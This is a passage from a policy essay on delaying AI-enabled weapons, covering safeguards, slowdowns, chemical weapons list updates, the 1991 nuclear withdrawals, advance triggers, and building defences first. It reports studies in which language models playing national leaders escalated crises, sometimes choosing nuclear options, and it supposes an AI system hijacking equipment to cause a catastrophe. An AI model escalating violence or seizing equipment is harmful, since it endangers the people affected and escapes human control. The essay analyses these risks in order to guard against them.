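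Defenders can use each buffer only once. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and safeguards in the next version do not affect the old one. The next dangerous capability brings a new buffer, but defenders may still be dealing with the previous capability. In cybersecurity, most of the flaws reported under Project Glasswing were still unrepaired after about the time it takes open-weight models to catch up.

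Sometimes there may be no buffer, because a new technique could suddenly make models people already have much better at hacking. Toner accepts that the strategy might fail if several threats arrived within a few years. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also favours adaptation, because controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems, and such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

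### Slower AI development

Slowing AI itself would delay many weapons at once, including those nobody has thought of. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator who limits how widely people use a new technology. Waiting gives the regulator time to learn how dangerous the technology is and others time to make it safer. In the model, harm can be harder to reduce once use is widespread.

Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find a remedy at an average rate of 0.2 a year while use is limited, but 0.05 a year once it is widespread. The chance that they find one within five years is 63% (1 − e^(−0.2 × 5)) with limited use and 22% with widespread use.

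No regulator has that kind of authority over rival governments, and a government that secretly kept going could gain a lead. A slowdown would also hold back AI that designs vaccines or repairs software, so it would help most with work that AI does little to speed up, such as negotiating treaties and refitting buildings, and only if governments did that work in the meantime.

### Adding novichoks to the chemical weapons list

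On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. A second poisoning nearby that June killed a woman.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned such attacks, because it prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon. But its inspection system relies on lists of chemicals, which had not changed since 1997 and did not include novichoks. Adding novichoks to the strictest list would require countries to declare them and accept checks, as the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC* explains.

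| Date | Step | Months after the Salisbury poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose additions to the list | 7 |
| January 2019 | The convention's executive council approves them | 10 |
| April 2019 | Russia objects, which sends the matter to the full membership | 13 |
| November 2019 | The members adopt these additions and Russia's own | 21 |
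| June 2020 | The changes take effect | 27 |

Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls the agreement to add these agents an island of cooperation at a time of political gridlock. Russia denied any part in the poisoning and made its own proposal, which the council voted down in February 2019. Russia then revised its proposal and, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, dropped its objection to the other one once members accepted Russia's additions. The members approved both proposals on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019).

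Members could act within 21 months because the convention already had a permanent organisation, scientific advisers, a network of laboratories and a procedure for changing the lists without negotiating a new treaty. But they started the procedure only after an attack. In 2011, the scientific advisers had considered reports of novichoks but could not verify them, so the change came at least eight years after the problem first received official attention.

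The new list was also soon out of date. In August 2020, less than three months after it took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on the list. The molecule combined features of several chemicals that members had just added.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. American officials flew to Moscow to ask for similar steps. Soon after they arrived on 5 October, eight days after Bush's speech, Soviet officials gave them a copy of the speech in which Mikhail Gorbachev would announce such steps that evening.

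Corin estimates in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 weapons. The American stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. Koch, who worked on arms control for Bush's National Security Council, writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) that the stockpile had never fallen so far so quickly.

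A small group of officials prepared Bush's plan in three weeks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever*. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had made them fear that the Soviet government would lose control of its warheads. Most of the American cuts did not depend on a Soviet reply, so nobody had to negotiate them. Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, note that leaders can take such steps without asking their legislatures.

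Much of the thinking also predated the crisis. Bush took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years before, according to the National Security Archive, and an American military study had already recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, which was expensive and troublesome.

The withdrawals were not legally binding or subject to inspection. Russia's progress reports became less and less informative and then stopped, and several Russian officials have since denied that the promises still apply. Some critics think both countries would have scrapped the weapons anyway. Koch and the people she interviewed nevertheless consider the initiative a success, partly because the United States had been willing to act alone.

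Rivals would probably take longer to give up a new weapon they valued. In 1991 American commanders no longer wanted many of the weapons, and in 2019 governments were adding chemicals to a ban they had already accepted.

### Agreements with advance triggers

Governments could negotiate a limit before a crisis and agree on an event that would bring it into force. That event might be a test showing that an AI model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, or the first deployment of a certain kind of weapon.

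The naval treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but it had a trigger that would raise the limit to 16 inches if Japan and other naval powers had not accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. States can probably agree more easily on a trigger that lifts a restriction than on one that makes them stop something they are already doing.

*d/acc* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes a way to make AI developers pause. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies sent weekly approvals. The same approvals would cover every machine, so the bodies could not exempt one country. If AI showed signs of catastrophic danger, they could withhold approval and cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

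This would save the time normally spent negotiating a pause, but governments would first have to agree to install the chips. They would also have to trust the bodies to act on evidence that might be disputed. A country that expected to lose from a trigger would have good reason to hide test results or deny that they met the threshold.

Thresholds also become outdated. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million.

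### Bans on effects and AI help for negotiators

A ban on a weapon's effects usually lasts longer than a ban on particular devices. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* argues that AI, cyber and space technologies have so many uses that governments should concentrate on how armed forces behave. Governments could, for example, forbid space weapons that damage essential civilian infrastructure.

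The Chemical Weapons Convention's general ban covered the poison used on Navalny, but inspectors need to know which chemicals to look for. A treaty on a fast-moving technology could combine a broad ban with a technical list that members can update quickly.

AI might help diplomats compare drafts or find exchanges that satisfy everyone, as the two sets of chemicals did in 2019. There is little direct evidence that it would, and experiments on a related task are discouraging. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar dangers.

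Today's models may behave differently, and drafting a treaty is very different from commanding an army. But better drafting would not have overcome Russia's objections to a mandate for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. AI may do more for agreements by helping states check compliance, if it can do so without revealing their secrets.

### Developing the defence first

Differential technology development means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) suggests delaying technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies protect people from it, as vaccines do from a pathogen. Substitutes provide the same benefit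 with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal.

Solar power is also good evidence that policy can change the order in which technologies arrive. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin credits its fall in price to decades of work by engineers, companies and governments that were worried about the climate. Sandberg adds that this order is often a matter of chance. People could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, which would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

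The approach requires governments to foresee what a technology will do and to have some influence over when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. An earlier version of *Differential technology development* says the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

A defence can be developed before a weapon and still be ready after it if installation is slow. Suppose a weapon needs six years of research and no production, while the defence needs five years of research and three of installation. If both projects start now, people are exposed for two years. If AI makes research ten times faster but installation still takes three years, the weapon arrives after 0.6 years and the defence after 3.5, so people are exposed for 2.9 years.

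Slowing AI so that research ran only five times faster would barely help, because exposure would still last 2.8 years. A defence that needed no research, such as air filters, would help more, reducing exposure from 2.4 years to 1.8. Installing the filters before either project began would leave no gap.

Buterin's version, defensive acceleration or "d/acc", favours defences that do not give more power to a central authority. In the 2042 pandemic he imagines, filtered air, personal virus detectors and masks provide most of the protection, and the outbreak ends within two months. He is reluctant to slow technology, but in his 2025 essay he took seriously the complaint that superintelligent AI might arrive before these defences, and he proposed the hardware pause partly in reply.

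The essay lists progress such as open-source vaccines and growing interest in clean indoor air, but does not measure how much harm these have prevented. The clearest measured results from 2025 and 2026 concern software. A software update greatly improved DNA screening, and AI found software flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

Small improvements in a defender's speed can have large effects. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get past several defences before anyone detects them. In a simple version, the chance of success is

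1 / (1 + r)ⁿ

Here n is the number of defences, and r is the rate at which defenders detect an intruder divided by the rate at which the intruder gets past each defence. With ten defences and equal rates, one attack in 1,024 succeeds. If defenders detect intruders twice as fast, one in 59,049 succeeds, which would offset a 58-fold increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a person to approve large transfers.

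*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence alone, because defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. If defences had an independent 90% chance of being good enough in each of five fields, the chance of them being good enough in all five would be 59%.

### Help for attackers, fear among rivals and too little money

Defensive research can help attackers. It can give an insider skill and materials, as with the anthrax letters of 2001, and a software patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Funders can reduce this danger by favouring protection that reveals little an attacker could use, such as masks, filters and automatic updates. They cannot avoid it entirely, because making a vaccine requires studying the pathogen.

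Rivals may also see a defence as preparation for an attack. A missile shield is the usual example, but a country that secretly vaccinated its soldiers against an unusual germ would cause similar alarm. Sharing the vaccines and publishing the plans would make such a programme less threatening. Cleaning the air in schools and offices probably wouldn't alarm anyone.

Paying for protection may be the hardest problem. Buterin argues that the pursuit of profit will not automatically produce the right technologies. Protection is an example, because much of its benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. If a $100 filter saves its owner $40 and other people $90, it is worth buying, but the owner will not buy it. Governments can pay part of the cost, require the protection or order it in advance. Buterin also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses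 it to cause a catastrophe. That would give them a strong reason to improve their security, but it could ruin a hospital that cannot afford to replace its old computers.

| Measure | Delay it changes | Best evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on AI models | Lengthens the time until a capability spreads | Anthropic blocked many requests from a group building a rocket | They do not bind people who run their own models |
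| Staged release | Lengthens the time until a capability spreads | Defenders get a lead of about six months in cybersecurity | Repairs often take longer than that |
| Control of materials | Lengthens the time until a weapon arrives or spreads | Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than expected | Software needs no rare material |
| Slower AI development | Lengthens the time until weapons arrive | Mostly theoretical models | Rivals may continue, and defensive research slows too |
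| Treaty lists that members can update | Shortens the time to agreement | Members listed novichoks 21 months after Salisbury | New variants escape the list |
| Matching withdrawals | Shortens the time to agreement | The Soviet Union responded within eight days in 1991 | No inspections, and many of the weapons were no longer wanted |
| Advance triggers | Shortens the time to agreement | The 1936 naval clause worked, but it loosened a limit | Parties can dispute the trigger, and thresholds become outdated |
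| Bans on effects | Shortens the time to agreement | The chemical weapons ban covered the unlisted poison used on Navalny | Inspectors do not know what to look for |
| AI help for negotiators | Might shorten the time to agreement | Little direct evidence | It does not change what governments want |
| Defensive research first | Shortens the time to a defence | Public support made solar power cheap | Installation can still be slow |
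| Broad defences installed early | Can remove the wait for a defence | Filters work on germs nobody has identified | Buyers pay for benefits that go to others |
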